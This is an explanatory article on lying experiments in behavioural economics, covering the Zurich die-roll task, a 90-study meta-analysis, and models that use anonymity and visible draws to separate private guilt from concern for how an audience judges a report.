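# Using anonymity in lying experiments to separate concern for an audience from private guilt

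## Why people report honestly when no lie can be proved

In a lying experiment, a method used in experimental economics and psychology, each participant privately sees a random outcome, such as a die roll or a coin toss, and tells the experimenter what it was. The outcome is called the draw, and the participant's answer is called the report. Payment depends only on the report. Nobody else sees the draw, so nobody can prove that any particular report is false, and a person who cares only about money should claim the best-paid outcome whatever the draw was. Economists assumed for decades that people would do this, but in the experiments many people give up money that they could have taken at no risk.

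Economists call the reluctance to lie, even when no lie can be proved, lying aversion. It matters outside the laboratory because a shopkeeper's tax return, a doctor's diagnosis and an expert's advice all rest on information that other people cannot easily check. In contract theory, *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) treats lying aversion as a well-documented regularity that an employer can exploit when choosing the rules under which workers report. Some people may dislike lying even if nobody will ever know, while others may mainly want the experimenter not to think of them as liars. Experimenters vary anonymity to tell these motives apart, because only the dislike of lying should still restrain people when nobody can tell who made a report.

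### The die-roll task

Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, designed the task on which most of this literature builds. They ran it with students in Zurich between 2004 and 2007, adding it to the end of other researchers' sessions because it took less than ten minutes. Each participant received a six-sided die and read on a screen that it would determine a small extra payment for filling in a questionnaire. A first roll of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 paid that many Swiss francs (a franc was worth about $0.80 at the time), and a 6 paid nothing. The participant rolled, remembered the number, rolled again to check that the die was fair, and then typed in the first number and the corresponding payment.

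Several details made lying easy. The experimenters stayed out of the room. Because of the extra rolls, the number showing on the desk no longer revealed the roll that counted, and a participant who wanted a better number could often report one that had really come up on another roll. Making the 6 worthless also helped, since someone who rolls the highest number and gets nothing may feel entitled to correct the unfairness.

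The table below shows what the 389 first-time participants in the baseline version reported. The last column is simple arithmetic on their reports and does not account for chance variation.

| Payment claimed (francs) | Share of participants | Share if everyone were honest | Least possible share of false reports in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 1 | 7.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 16.7% | 0% |
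| 3 | 12.6% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 16.7% | 39% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 16.7% | 52% |

No single report can prove that a participant lied, because anyone who claimed 5 francs may have rolled a 5. But an honest group would have reported each number about equally often. Only about one person in six can have rolled a 5, so at least 18 of the 35 percentage points in the bottom row must come from people who rolled something else. By the same reasoning, false fours account for at least 10 or 11 points. In total, at least about 29% of participants lied.

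Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also estimated the share of each type of participant. Suppose some participants always report their true roll. One in six of them will roll a 6 and claim nothing. If nobody else claims nothing, the 6.4% who did so are a sixth of the honest participants, which makes the honest share about 39%. If some of those who claimed nothing had rolled a better number, the honest share is smaller, so 39% is an upper limit.

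People who always claim the maximum, a share *m* of participants, all report a 5, as does everyone else who rolls one, so 35.0% = *m* + (1 − *m*)/6 and *m* = 22%. This is also an upper limit, because some of those who falsely claimed 5 francs might have told the truth after a better roll. The upper limits for always-honest and always-greedy people add up to 61%, so at least 39% of participants were neither. This figure matches the upper limit on the honest share only by coincidence.

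Some of that remainder told partial lies. A full lie falsely reports the best-paid outcome, while a partial lie falsely reports one that pays less. The evidence for partial lies is the excess of fours, which seems odd because someone who was willing to lie and could not be caught would have earned another franc by reporting a 5.

One explanation is that some people disguise their lies by claiming less than the maximum. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi asked 41 newcomers to guess what earlier participants had claimed, and paid them for accuracy. On average, the newcomers expected 28% to claim 5 francs but only 17% to claim 4, the share that honest reports would produce, so a claim of 4 did not look suspicious to them.

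Another possible reason is that people dislike being greedy or appearing so, even when no lying is involved. To test this, the same experimenters removed the die roll and let 34 people simply choose a payment between 0 and 5 francs. Twenty-nine took all 5 francs, four took 4 francs and one took 1 franc. The group was small, but the result suggests that a little of the restraint in the die task would remain even if people could take more money without lying.

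Restraint also weakened with experience. Among 111 people who took part twice, the share claiming 5 francs rose from 32% to 52%, though some still claimed nothing the second time.

### The evidence from 90 studies

A single group of Zurich students could be unusual. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined data from 90 studies with the same basic design, covering 44,390 participants in 47 countries. A little over half were students; the others included children, bankers and nuns. Because the studies used dice, coins and urns with different payments, they put every report on a common scale, where −1 is the worst-paid report, +1 the best-paid, and 0 the payment that an honest group would earn on average. The six possible reports of a die roll become −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

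The average was 0.234, meaning that participants took a bit less than a quarter of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical task with a top payment of $1, they earned 62 cents, while honest reporting would have earned about 50 cents and full lying the whole dollar. This average gives more weight to people who made many reports. If each person counts once, it rises to 0.321, or almost a third.

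Larger stakes hardly changed what people reported. The maximum gain from misreporting ranged from a few cents to $50, and an extra dollar changed the average report by about 0.005 points or less, lowering it in comparisons between studies and raising it in comparisons within them.

It is less clear how far to trust the average of 0.234. Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) argue in *Meaningless Means #3*, a Data Colada blog post, that pooled averages are often meaningless because they combine results that are not comparable. They were criticizing a different meta-analysis of dishonesty experiments, but the criticism also applies to this average, and Abeler and colleagues put little emphasis on its exact value.

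The patterns within the studies are better supported, because they recur across treatments. Participants in a treatment never all made the same report. When all outcomes were equally likely, people reported better-paid ones more often. In tasks with more than three possible outcomes, people over-reported at least one outcome below the maximum, so partial lying was not limited to Zurich.

These patterns rule out some explanations but are consistent with many others. People who cared only about money would all report the maximum. In the models that Abeler and colleagues examined, people who cared only about money and about whether others thought them liars would often cluster on a single report, which never happens in the data. Eleven models could still reproduce every pattern, including one in which people privately dislike lying and don't care what others think. So Abeler and colleagues ran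 new experiments, with about 1,600 participants, to test points on which these models made different predictions.

In one experiment, participants drew a chip worth £4 or £10 from an envelope. The chance of drawing £10 was 10% for some and 60% for others. Given the group sizes, about 131 people in each condition should have drawn £4. In the 10% condition, 80 people reported £4, which implies that 39% of those who drew it lied. In the 60% condition, only 43 did, which implies that 67% lied. A purely private cost of lying cannot explain the difference, because it depends only on what a person drew and reported, and the lie was the same in both conditions. A concern for appearances can explain it, because a claim of £10 is easier to believe when most people do draw £10.

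Another possible explanation is that people hate earning less than others, which would also make them lie more when they expect others to hold £10. A further experiment therefore changed what participants believed about others but kept the odds the same. Participants first imagined groups in which few or many people had reported £10. Their average estimate of how many people really had done so was 41% after imagining few and 62% after imagining many. The share who reported £10 themselves fell from 55% to 49% between the same two conditions, a difference well within chance. That counts against the idea that people lie because others do, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 15 points or more.

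In the remaining tests, people over-reported less when the experimenter could see the true draw, and nobody who knew the draw was visible reported less than they had drawn. Only two of the models fit all the results, and both combine a preference for being honest with a preference for being seen as honest.

That conclusion holds relative to the models compared. Abeler and colleagues point to a rival model by M. Dufwenberg and M. A. Dufwenberg, in which people care how much an audience thinks they have cheated, not just whether it thinks they have. This concern can account for the original die-roll results, so the distribution of reports alone does not settle whether people have any private aversion to lying.

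### Internal cost, image cost and two kinds of guilt

The internal cost of lying is the disutility that remains when nobody can link the report to the person. It can come from moral or religious conviction, from an unwillingness to defy whoever asked for the information, or from the wish to keep thinking of oneself as honest. Abeler and colleagues count this wish as a cost of lying rather than a concern for reputation. The distinction matters because Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi suspected that people lie only partially in part to keep a favourable self-image, and anonymity does not remove that motive, since people still know that they lied.

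The image cost is how much a participant dislikes looking like a probable liar to an audience. The audience is anyone the participant thinks may judge the report, whether the experimenter, other participants, an observer, or the person who hears the lie. An image cost arises even if the audience only suspects a lie. In the baseline die task, the experimenters could match each report to a participant, and anyone who has seen the distribution of reports knows that at least half of the fives are false.

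Some papers call the internal cost guilt, a word with two meanings in this literature. *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication* (Sun and Papadokonstantaki, 2023) uses it for an internalised social norm of honesty, which makes people feel bad about a false report. *Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) uses it for distress at letting another person down, and models it with psychological game theory, where a player's utility can depend on beliefs as well as outcomes. If someone expected to earn *E* and ends up with *x*, the let-down is the larger of 0 and *E* − *x*. A player with "simple guilt" loses utility equal to θ, the player's sensitivity to guilt, times the part of the let-down that the player could have avoided. A player with "guilt from blame" cares instead about how much let-down the other person thinks the player meant to cause.

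Their example shows how anonymity affects simple guilt and guilt from blame. Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob decide at the same moment whether to steal it. A lone thief gets the $2, and two thieves get $1 each. Cleo is left with nothing either way and sees only that her money is gone. Suppose that θ, the sensitivity to guilt, lies between 1 and 2, and that everyone expects both Ann and Bob to abstain. With simple guilt, a thief would gain 2 and suffer 2θ, which is more than 2, so neither steals. Guilt from blame depends on how likely Cleo thinks it is that a particular person stole. Because she cannot tell who did it, she must put that probability at one half or less for at least one of them. That person would suffer at most θ, which is less than the 2 gained, and so would steal.

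Guilt about letting someone down explains behaviour in the die task poorly. The person let down would be the experimenter, who pays out more than expected, but a participant who truly rolled a 5 receives the same payout as one who made it up. In the version that Abeler and colleagues modelled, this kind of guilt should lead some people to report less than they drew, but none of their 133 participants did so when the draws were visible. From here on, guilt means only the internalised norm of honesty.

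To separate concern for an audience from private guilt, an experimenter can run the same task under two conditions that differ only in whether the audience can tell who made which report. In the double-anonymous version of the die task, for example, even the experimenter cannot link a report to a participant. The audience may still conclude that many of the reported fives are lies, but it cannot think worse of any particular person for reporting one, so only private guilt should hold people back. The difference in reports between the identified and anonymous conditions, called the anonymity effect, then measures how much concern for an audience contributed. If that concern were the only reason for honesty, all anonymous participants would claim the maximum, and if it played no part, reports would look the same in both conditions.

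## What anonymity removes in the model

The size of the anonymity effect depends on how much participants care about their image and on how suspicious the audience is, which in turn depends on how many people lie. A small model of these links can show why the effect may be modest even among people who care a great deal about looking honest.

### The three terms

In the model of Sun and Papadokonstantaki, a participant who draws *i* and falsely reports *j* has the utility

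*U* = *j* − [*t* + *c*(*i*, *j*)] + γρ(*j*)

The first term is money, since a report of *j* pays *j* units. The bracket is the internal cost, which is zero if the report is true. It has a fixed part, *t*, that a person bears for any lie, and a part, *c*, that can grow with the distance between the draw and the report. *t* varies from person to person, and only the person concerned knows it. The last term is image. The audience thinks the report is true with probability ρ(*j*), and γ, which is the same for everyone, converts that probability into money. With γ = 4, a participant would pay 4 units to turn an audience that is certain of a lie into one that is certain of the truth. The image cost of a report is therefore γ × [1 − ρ(*j*)].

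The audience's belief follows from what people actually do:

ρ(*j*) = (share of people who draw *j* and report it) / (share of people who report *j*)

If 100 people report a 5 and 60 of them rolled one, ρ(5) is 0.6 for all 100, honest or not. In equilibrium, each participant makes the report that is best for them given the audience's beliefs, and those beliefs match how people actually report. Universal honesty cannot be an equilibrium because the audience would trust every report, and anyone who felt very little private guilt about lying could then take the top payment without arousing suspicion.

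For anonymous participants, Sun and Papadokonstantaki replace the image term with a constant, ρ₀. However low it is, it stays the same whatever a given participant reports, so it cannot affect the choice between reports. What remains is a comparison of money with internal cost, and a participant lies if

*j* − *i* > *t* + *c*(*i*, *j*)

(Sun and Papadokonstantaki print this condition with the sign of *c* reversed, but their utility function implies the version given here.)

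The image term is exactly constant only in a very large group. Suppose ten people take part and the audience knows who they are but not who reported what. Each suspicious report then makes all ten look slightly worse, so the person who made it still bears about a tenth of the damage to image.

Sun and Papadokonstantaki took the three-part structure from Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, and Khalmetski and Sliwka (2017), *Disguising Lies*. They added anonymity and vague reports, which name several numbers at once. Khalmetski and Sliwka subtract γ times the probability of a lie, where Sun and Papadokonstantaki add γ times the probability of the truth. The two expressions differ only by the constant γ, so they imply the same behaviour. Khalmetski and Sliwka also restrict the internal cost more tightly, which lets them solve for the whole distribution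 of reports. Abeler and colleagues fitted a simple model of this kind, with a fixed internal cost and an image cost proportional to the probability of having lied. The model reproduced both the pooled data from the 90 studies and the results of their own experiments, and both costs were important.

### An example with two outcomes

Suppose a fair coin decides between a low and a high draw, and reporting high pays 4 more than reporting low. The internal cost equals *t*, which is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across participants. With γ = 4, being seen as definitely a liar would hurt as much as losing the extra 4.

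Anonymous participants who drew low lie if *t* is below 4, which is true of 40% of them. Half of all participants drew high and report it, and another 20% drew low and lie, so 70% of all reports are high.

For identified participants, the image cost matters too. Nobody gains from falsely claiming the low outcome, so a low report is above suspicion. Call the new threshold *t*\*. Out of 100 participants, 50 report high honestly and 5*t*\* do so falsely, so the chance that a high report is false is *t*\*/(10 + *t*\*). A participant exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between lying and telling the truth, which means that the money left after the internal cost equals the image cost:

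4 − *t*\* = 4*t*\*/(10 + *t*\*)

This rearranges to *t*\*² + 10*t*\* − 40 = 0, and the positive solution is about 3.06. So about 31% of those who drew low lie, and 65% of all reports are high. Anonymity changes the share of high reports by only about 5 percentage points, which an experiment of ordinary size could easily miss.

The effect is small because an identified participant never bears the full γ of 4. The image cost of a high report is γ times the share of high reports that are false. That share is only 23.4%, so the image cost is 0.94. If the audience expected 40% of those who drew low to lie, as they do under anonymity, the image cost would be 1.14, and only those with *t* below 2.86 would lie. Fewer high reports would then be false, so the image cost would fall and some people would start lying again. The threshold settles at 3.06.

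The same feedback weakens even a very strong concern for image. The next table keeps everything else in the example fixed and changes γ.

| γ | Share of those who drew low who lie | Share of all reports that are high | Chance that a high report is false | Image cost of a high report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same behaviour as under anonymity) | 40% | 70% | 29% | 0 |
| 4 | 31% | 65% | 23% | 0.94 |
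| 12 | 20% | 60% | 17% | 2.00 |
| 20 | 15% | 57% | 13% | 2.54 |

γ has to be three times the prize to halve the number of lies, so a small anonymity effect is poor evidence that people care little about their image.

The odds of the draw matter as well. If the chance of drawing high is 10% instead of 50% and γ is again 4, then 46% of anonymous reports are high but only about 25% of identified ones, a gap of 21 points. Concern for image is no stronger than before, but with so few genuine high draws, even a modest number of liars makes a high report look doubtful. The same mechanism can explain why fewer people lied in the chip experiment of Abeler and colleagues when the £10 chip was rare.

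### Why some people lie only a little

Partial lying is possible only when there are more than two outcomes. Image concerns then give some liars a reason to claim less than the maximum, as in the Zurich die-roll data.

In an example with six equally likely outcomes that pay 0 to 5, *t* is still spread evenly between 0 and 10 and γ is still 4. If all liars claimed a 5, nobody would doubt a reported 4. A liar who switched from 5 to 4 would lose one unit of money but avoid the whole image cost, which exceeds one unit once more than a quarter of the fives are false. Some liars therefore switch to 4, which makes fours a little suspicious too, until both reports are equally attractive.

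Khalmetski and Sliwka show that the rest of the equilibrium follows from this balance. Every false report that people make in equilibrium must leave a liar with the same sum of money and image, so the share of reports that are false rises linearly with the payment. In the example, 39% of the fives and 14% of the fours are false, and 5 − 4 × 0.39 and 4 − 4 × 0.14 both come to about 3.46. A 3 pays less than that even if nobody doubts it, so no liar claims a 3. People who rolled a 4 or 5 tell the truth, since a false report would bring them nothing extra and cost them *t*. The following table gives the resulting shares.

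| Report | If everyone were honest | Identified | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 12.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 14.2% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 15.9% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 19.3% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 27.1% | 41.7% |

The model predicts that anonymity nearly doubles the share of participants who lie, from 13% to 25%, and raises the average payment from 3.01 to 3.42. Identified participants report more fours than honest people would, but under anonymity every liar reports a 5, so fives become more common and fours fall below the honest level.

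If γ is smaller than the one-unit step between payments, all liars claim the maximum even when the audience can identify them. As γ grows, fewer people lie, but those who do report a wider range of numbers, and in the limit every report except the lowest might be false. Khalmetski and Sliwka note that this wider range can harm someone who must act on a report. For example, a doctor's patient might prefer frequent lies that all give the same diagnosis to rarer lies that could involve any diagnosis.

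A higher internal cost also reduces lying, but it narrows the range of false reports, because the top report is more believable when there are fewer liars.

Partial lies are a sign of image concern only if the internal cost does not rise too steeply with the size of the lie. Khalmetski and Sliwka added a cost proportional to the size of the lie and found that it only rescales *t* and γ, so anonymous liars would still claim the maximum. If the cost grows faster than in proportion, people can lie partially even with nobody watching. For example, if the internal cost is two-ninths of the square of the overstatement, overstating by 2 yields a net gain of 1.11 and overstating by 3 yields only 1, so an anonymous liar would overstate by 2. Sun and Papadokonstantaki exclude this case by assuming that one large lie never costs more than the smaller lies that add up to it.

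Some evidence supports that assumption. When the experimenter can see the draw, most people either tell the truth or claim the maximum, and few tell partial lies. If people told partial lies because guilt rises steeply with the size of the lie, these lies should be just as common when the draw is visible.

### Why identified liars also lie when anonymous

In this model, anonymity cannot make anyone more honest if they report a single number. Anyone who lies when identified would also lie after the same draw when anonymous.

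An example shows how Sun and Papadokonstantaki's proof works. Suppose an identified participant rolls a 2 and prefers to claim a 5. Since lying causes guilt and telling the truth doesn't, the 5 must be better than the 2 in money and image combined. People who rolled some other number and are willing to lie would feel the same guilt whichever false number they picked, so they too would pick 5 over 2. (If guilt depends on the size of the lie, the assumption about large and small lies ensures the same result.) So nobody falsely claims a 2, and the audience can trust every reported 2.

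The participant therefore cannot have lied to look better, because truthfully reporting a 2 already gave the best possible image. The extra money alone must have outweighed the private guilt. Anonymity changes neither the money nor the guilt, so the lie is still worthwhile.

Therefore, at every draw, at least as many people lie when anonymous as when identified, and average earnings are higher under anonymity. In the six-outcome example, nobody who rolled a 4 lies when identified, but 10% of them do when anonymous.

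The argument relies on everyone having the same γ. Suppose that one participant in the two-outcome example has γ = 20 and *t* = 0.5, and draws high. Truthfully reporting high would reduce this person's utility by 20 × 0.234, or 4.7, through image. Falsely reporting low would reduce it by 4.5, of which 4 is lost money and 0.5 is internal cost. So this person understates the draw when identified and tells the truth when anonymous. Anonymity still raises the report, so the prediction that average reports go up still holds.

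### Image without any internal cost

The rival model mentioned earlier, from Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2016), *Lies in Disguise – A Theoretical Analysis of Cheating*, has no internal cost, only a dislike of seeming to have cheated by a lot. If someone claims a 5, the audience's suspicion that the true number was 0 hurts them five times as much as an equally strong suspicion that it was 4. In the models with γ, both suspicions hurt equally.

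These preferences allow many equilibria. If the sensitivity to suspected cheating is between 1 and 2, everyone might claim the maximum, or everyone might claim 0 because the audience would assume that anyone who claimed more had really drawn a 0. Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg consider another equilibrium more plausible, in which nobody understates and the chance of falsely claiming a given number is the same for everyone who drew a lower one. With a sensitivity of 3, their formulas give 37.5% fives and 26.8% fours, close to the 35.0% and 27.2% in Zurich. The fit is worse for zeros, with 1.8% predicted and 6.4% observed. Participants in this equilibrium all have the same preferences, so the mixture of honest reports, partial lies and full lies need not come from different types of people.

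Taken at face value, this model predicts that everyone will claim the maximum under anonymity, because they have nothing to lose by lying. In models where people dislike lying itself, many stay honest even when anonymous. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi found no significant difference when they made reports untraceable, and Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg acknowledge that this seems to contradict their central premise.

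People may act as their own audience, disliking a report that an observer would find suspicious even when no observer exists. If so, the model applies unchanged to anonymous participants, and hiding their identity removes nothing. An experiment that finds no anonymity effect therefore cannot show whether people dislike lying itself or dislike doing what would look like lying. This report classifies both as internal costs.

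### Judging the act or the person

An audience may care more about what sort of person would make a report than about whether that report was a lie. Fries (2024), in *Signaling motives in lying games*, compares the two concerns. People may want the audience to think that their report is true (a "deed-based" image, as in the models with γ) or that they have a high *t*, meaning that they strongly dislike lying (a "character-based" image). The two models that survived the tests of Abeler and colleagues differ in which of these images people care about.

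In the two-outcome example, the two kinds of image can lead to the same behaviour. Someone who reports low must have a *t* between 3.06 and 10, so the audience estimates it at about 6.5. High reports come from honest people, whose *t* averages 5, and liars, whose *t* averages about 1.5, so the audience's estimate is about 4.2. Reporting high therefore lowers the estimate by 2.3 points. If participants value each point at 0.4, the image cost is 0.94, as before, and the same 31% lie. Anonymity removes either kind of image cost, so we cannot tell from an anonymity effect alone which kind people care about.

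The difference appears when the population or beliefs about it change. Suppose that *t* is spread between 0 and 20 instead of 0 and 10, so that some people now hate lying far more than anyone did before. A smaller share of people lie, and a high report becomes more believable. If the audience judges the act, lying is now safer, and the threshold rises from 3.06 to 3.42. If it judges character, a second effect outweighs this one. An honest low report could now come from someone of exceptional integrity, so liars look worse by comparison, and the threshold falls to 2.97. A participant with *t* = 3.2 would start lying in the first case, and one with *t* = 3 would stop in the second.

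Fries uses this contrast to interpret the excuse that nobody is perfect. People who accept it believe that few others are exceptionally honest. If they care about whether the audience thinks they lied, this belief should make them lie less, because the audience will suspect more lies. If they care about what the audience thinks of their character, it can make them lie more, because telling the truth no longer earns much admiration.

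The evidence does not settle whether people care more about being suspected of a lie or about what the lie implies about their character. Fries cites Bašić and Quercia (2022), in which observers were less willing to lend money to or employ people who had reported higher payoffs. This shows that observers draw conclusions about character, but not that participants anticipate them. In an experiment by Le Maux and colleagues (2021), people changed their behaviour when they learned what others had done, even though the experimenters could see every lie. A purely deed-based concern, about being suspected of a lie, cannot explain this, because the experimenters knew who had lied whatever other people did. Other experiments that told participants how often people lie mostly found no average effect, but those who had underestimated lying tended to lie more afterwards, and those who had overestimated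 it tended to lie less. Fries considers that pattern inconsistent with the deed-based model but warns that such designs give experimenters little control over what participants conclude from the information.

Which image matters probably depends on the setting. A student who claims to be ill on exam day will meet the professor again and may care about seeming trustworthy in general. A taxpayer may only want to avoid filing a return that looks dishonest.

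Fries also proposes a test in which people first choose whether to apply for a chance to do a task where lying pays. If they care only about the act, everyone should apply, since applying is not a lie. If they care about character, only those who plan to lie should apply, because applying shows the audience that they have few scruples. Hiding who made which report would not prevent this damage to their image if the audience could still see who had applied. Most lying experiments avoid the problem by describing the task only after people have signed up, and Abeler and colleagues left out of their 90 studies any that let people opt in after learning the rules.

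## Choosing what to hide: the person or the true draw

The double-anonymous die roll hides the participant's identity, and the draw stays private. An experimenter can also make the draw observable, for example by having a computer roll the die and save the result, so that every lie can be detected. Both changes affect what the audience can think of a participant, but they act on different parts of the participant's concern for their image.

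An audience can know who made a report without knowing the true draw, or know that somebody lied without knowing who. Papers often use "observability" for both kinds of knowledge. *Observability and lying* (Fries et al., 2021) varies the observability of the draw and of the report, and finds that seeing the draws lowers cheating while making reports anonymous leaves the average unchanged. Here, verifiability means that the audience can learn the draw, and anonymity means that it cannot tell who made which report.

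The table shows how each combination affects the image cost. As before, γ is a participant's image cost when the audience is certain they lied, and ρ(*j*) is the probability the audience assigns to a report of *j* being true.

| Audience knows who reported | Audience knows the draw | Example | Image cost of falsely reporting *j* | Image cost of truthfully reporting *j* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Ordinary die roll | γ × [1 − ρ(*j*)] | γ × [1 − ρ(*j*)] |
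| Yes | Yes | Computer saves each person's roll | γ | 0 |
| No | No | Double-anonymous die roll | Same for every report | Same for every report |
| No | Yes | Computer saves rolls that nobody can trace to a person | Same for every report | Same for every report |

### Suspicion and the benefit of the doubt

Hiding the draw only partly protects a liar, because a high report still looks suspicious. The liar avoids γ × ρ, the benefit of the doubt, but still bears γ × (1 − ρ), the loss from suspicion. Making the person anonymous removes that remaining loss, whereas making the draw visible removes the benefit of the doubt.

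In the earlier example with a fair coin, a prize of 4 and γ = 4, about 23% of high reports were false. A liar lost 0.94 to suspicion, and the benefit of the doubt was worth 3.06. If the audience learns the draw, a liar loses the full 4, which cancels the prize, so nobody lies. The table gives the share of all reports that are high, for the fair coin and for a draw that comes up high only one time in ten.

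| Chance of a high draw | Anonymous | Identified, draw hidden | Identified, draw known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 65% | 50% |
| 10% | 46% | 25% | 10% |

The sizes of the effects of revealing the draw and hiding the person depend on how believable a high report is. With the fair coin, revealing the draw changes reports three times as much as hiding the person does. With the rare high draw, hiding the person has the larger effect (21 points against 15), because a high report is already so suspicious that revealing the draw removes little benefit of the doubt. So an experiment can find a large effect of revealing the draw and a small effect of hiding the person, as Fries and co-authors did, without contradiction.

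Visible draws should also change which lies people tell, since claiming a 4 no longer hides the lie once the audience knows the true draw. In the six-outcome example with γ = 4, the share of participants who lie falls from 13% to under 2%, and all who still lie claim the maximum.

If the audience knows the draws but cannot connect them to people, the model predicts no change from the ordinary anonymous condition. The audience may know exactly how many people lied, but its opinion of any one person does not depend on that person's report. As before, this is only approximate in a small group. With ten people and γ = 4, one more proven lie lowers each person's utility by about 0.4, compared with about 0.1 for one more suspicious report in the coin example.

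That prediction assumes that participants trust the procedure and don't mind a stranger seeing them lie if the stranger can't identify them. Sun and Papadokonstantaki's online experiment, described later, includes an anonymous condition with a known draw.

### When the experimenter can see the draw

Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, whose model has the three terms above, compared a private draw with one that a computer made and recorded. Partial lies became much rarer with the recorded draw, but full lies persisted. Abeler and colleagues found a similar result when the experimenter could see the draw. The model predicts this pattern if γ is not too large.

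Gneezy and colleagues could link each report to a participant, whereas Abeler and colleagues paid people through a double-anonymous procedure. That procedure puts their visible-draw condition in the last row of the first table, where the image cost should not depend on the report. Yet people over-reported less when the draw was visible. Abeler and colleagues read the drop as evidence that people want to be seen as honest, but on a strict reading of the model, an untraceable participant has no image to protect.

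Participants may not have fully believed that nobody could trace them, or people may dislike a lie being on record even if their name is not. The change of medium could also matter, since a number on a screen may feel more official than a chip from an envelope. The data do not separate these explanations, and only the first fits the model as it stands.

Participants may also doubt that the experimenter can see their draw. In *Reputation and lying aversion in the die roll paradigm*, Crede and von Bieberstein note that neither set of instructions told participants that the experimenter could check it. Some may have doubted that anyone could or would look, or found it convenient to believe that no one would. They would then behave as if the draw were private, which could explain why full lies persisted.

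Crede and von Bieberstein therefore removed the ambiguity. In December 2017 they ran the Zurich task at the University of Paderborn, with euros in place of francs. In two sessions, 56 people rolled a real die. In three others, 84 people read that the computer would save their roll but that nobody would check it when paying them, and then clicked a button to roll a die on the screen.

| Payment claimed (euros) | Share if everyone were honest | Real die | Digital die, announced as saved |
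|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 16.1% | 16.7% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 5.4% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 7.1% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 10.7% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |

With the real die, the excess of fours and fives implies that at least about a quarter of participants lied. With the digital die, the saved rolls show that 78 of 84 people (93%) reported their first roll correctly. Three overreported, and only one of them claimed the full 5 euros. Three underreported, and two of them probably misremembered, since they had entered their second roll. The average claim was 3.30 euros with the real die and 2.37 euros with the digital die, the latter slightly below the honest average of 2.50.

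Crede and von Bieberstein point out that this outcome is predicted by the Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg model, in which people care only about how much others think they cheated. If the draw is visible and a person's sensitivity to suspected cheating is above 1, every extra euro gained by lying damages their image by more than a euro's worth, so they tell the truth. Crede and von Bieberstein assume that their participants have a sensitivity of 3, the value that suited the Zurich data. This fits the claims of four and five, but it fits the claims of zero even worse than in Zurich. The model predicts that under 2% of the people with a real die would claim nothing, but 16% did. Some of them were presumably honest for reasons other than image.

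It is less certain that the announcement caused the difference. Crede and von Bieberstein changed the die and the instructions together, and had no group that used the digital die without the announcement. The contrast with earlier experiments, where full lies persisted, is therefore a comparison between laboratories. The sentence about saving the outcome may also have led participants to realize that the experiment was about cheating. Crede and von Bieberstein acknowledge that people may have feared real consequences, such as exclusion from future experiments, which is a different motive from wanting to look honest.

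Online experiments run into the same problem unintentionally, since the obvious way to produce a random draw is to show it on the participant's screen. *Eliciting dishonesty in online experiments* (Parra, 2024) compared such a game with one in which participants first picked a colour in their heads and then drew a colour from ten boxes on the screen. Visible draws discouraged lying so strongly that differences between treatments were harder to detect in the first game. If hardly anyone lies to begin with, a second change, such as making the reports anonymous, has little room to show an effect.

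People respond differently to a visible draw. In *Observability, Honesty, and the Social Image Costs of Lying*, Bosch-Rosa, Nosenzo and Neyse (2025) gave two tasks to respondents in the 2020 wave of the innovation sample of the Socio-Economic Panel, a large German household survey. A lie would be observable in one task but not in the other. Men, and people who had lived in East Germany in 1989, showed a stronger aversion to lying when lies were observable. Because each respondent did both tasks, they could notice the contrast, which may have made them more conscious of the observer than a single task would have.

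### When nobody could ever find out

Even a real die, rolled in private, may leave some participants wondering about a hidden camera or a loaded die. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017), in *Incentives and cheating*, suspected that this worry explains why larger stakes hardly affect lying. A bigger prize makes lying more attractive, but it may also make people more afraid of exposure. In their model, a person lies if

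gain − internal cost − fear of exposure > 0

where fear rises with both the gain and the perceived chance of exposure, and rises faster as the gain grows.

Kajackaite and Gneezy used a "mind game" to remove the fear of being caught lying. In the ordinary cheating game, the participant rolls a die in private and earns a prize for reporting a 5. In the mind game, the participant thinks of a number, rolls the die, and earns the prize for reporting that the two matched. Even a camera could not expose a lie in the mind game, because the number is only in the participant's head. They ran both games in San Diego with prizes of $1, $5, $20 and $50, and 75 people played each combination of game and prize.

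An honest person claims the prize one time in six in either game. The figures in brackets estimate the share of unlucky participants who lied as (*s* − 1/6) ÷ (5/6), where *s* is the share of all participants who claimed the prize.

| Prize | Cheating game: claimed the prize | Mind game: claimed the prize |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% (10% lied) | 32% (18% lied) |
| $5 | 29% (15% lied) | 47% (36% lied) |
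| $20 | 33% (20% lied) | 41% (29% lied) |
| $50 | 23% (8% lied) | 49% (39% lied) |

Lying was more common in the mind game at every prize, though with groups of this size the gap was statistically significant only at $5 and $50. The size of the prize made no reliable difference in the cheating game but did in the mind game. Kajackaite and Gneezy also ran a cheating game preceded by a dull typing task and a mind game in which a lie took the prize away from another participant. With these variants included, increasing the prize from $1 to $50 raised claims by about 20 points in the mind games and lowered them by 2 or 3 points in the cheating games. The difference between the two changes is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance.

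These results qualify the finding of an earlier meta-analysis of 90 studies that larger stakes hardly changed reports. Much of its evidence on large stakes came from these same cheating games, where fear of exposure could hide the effect of money.

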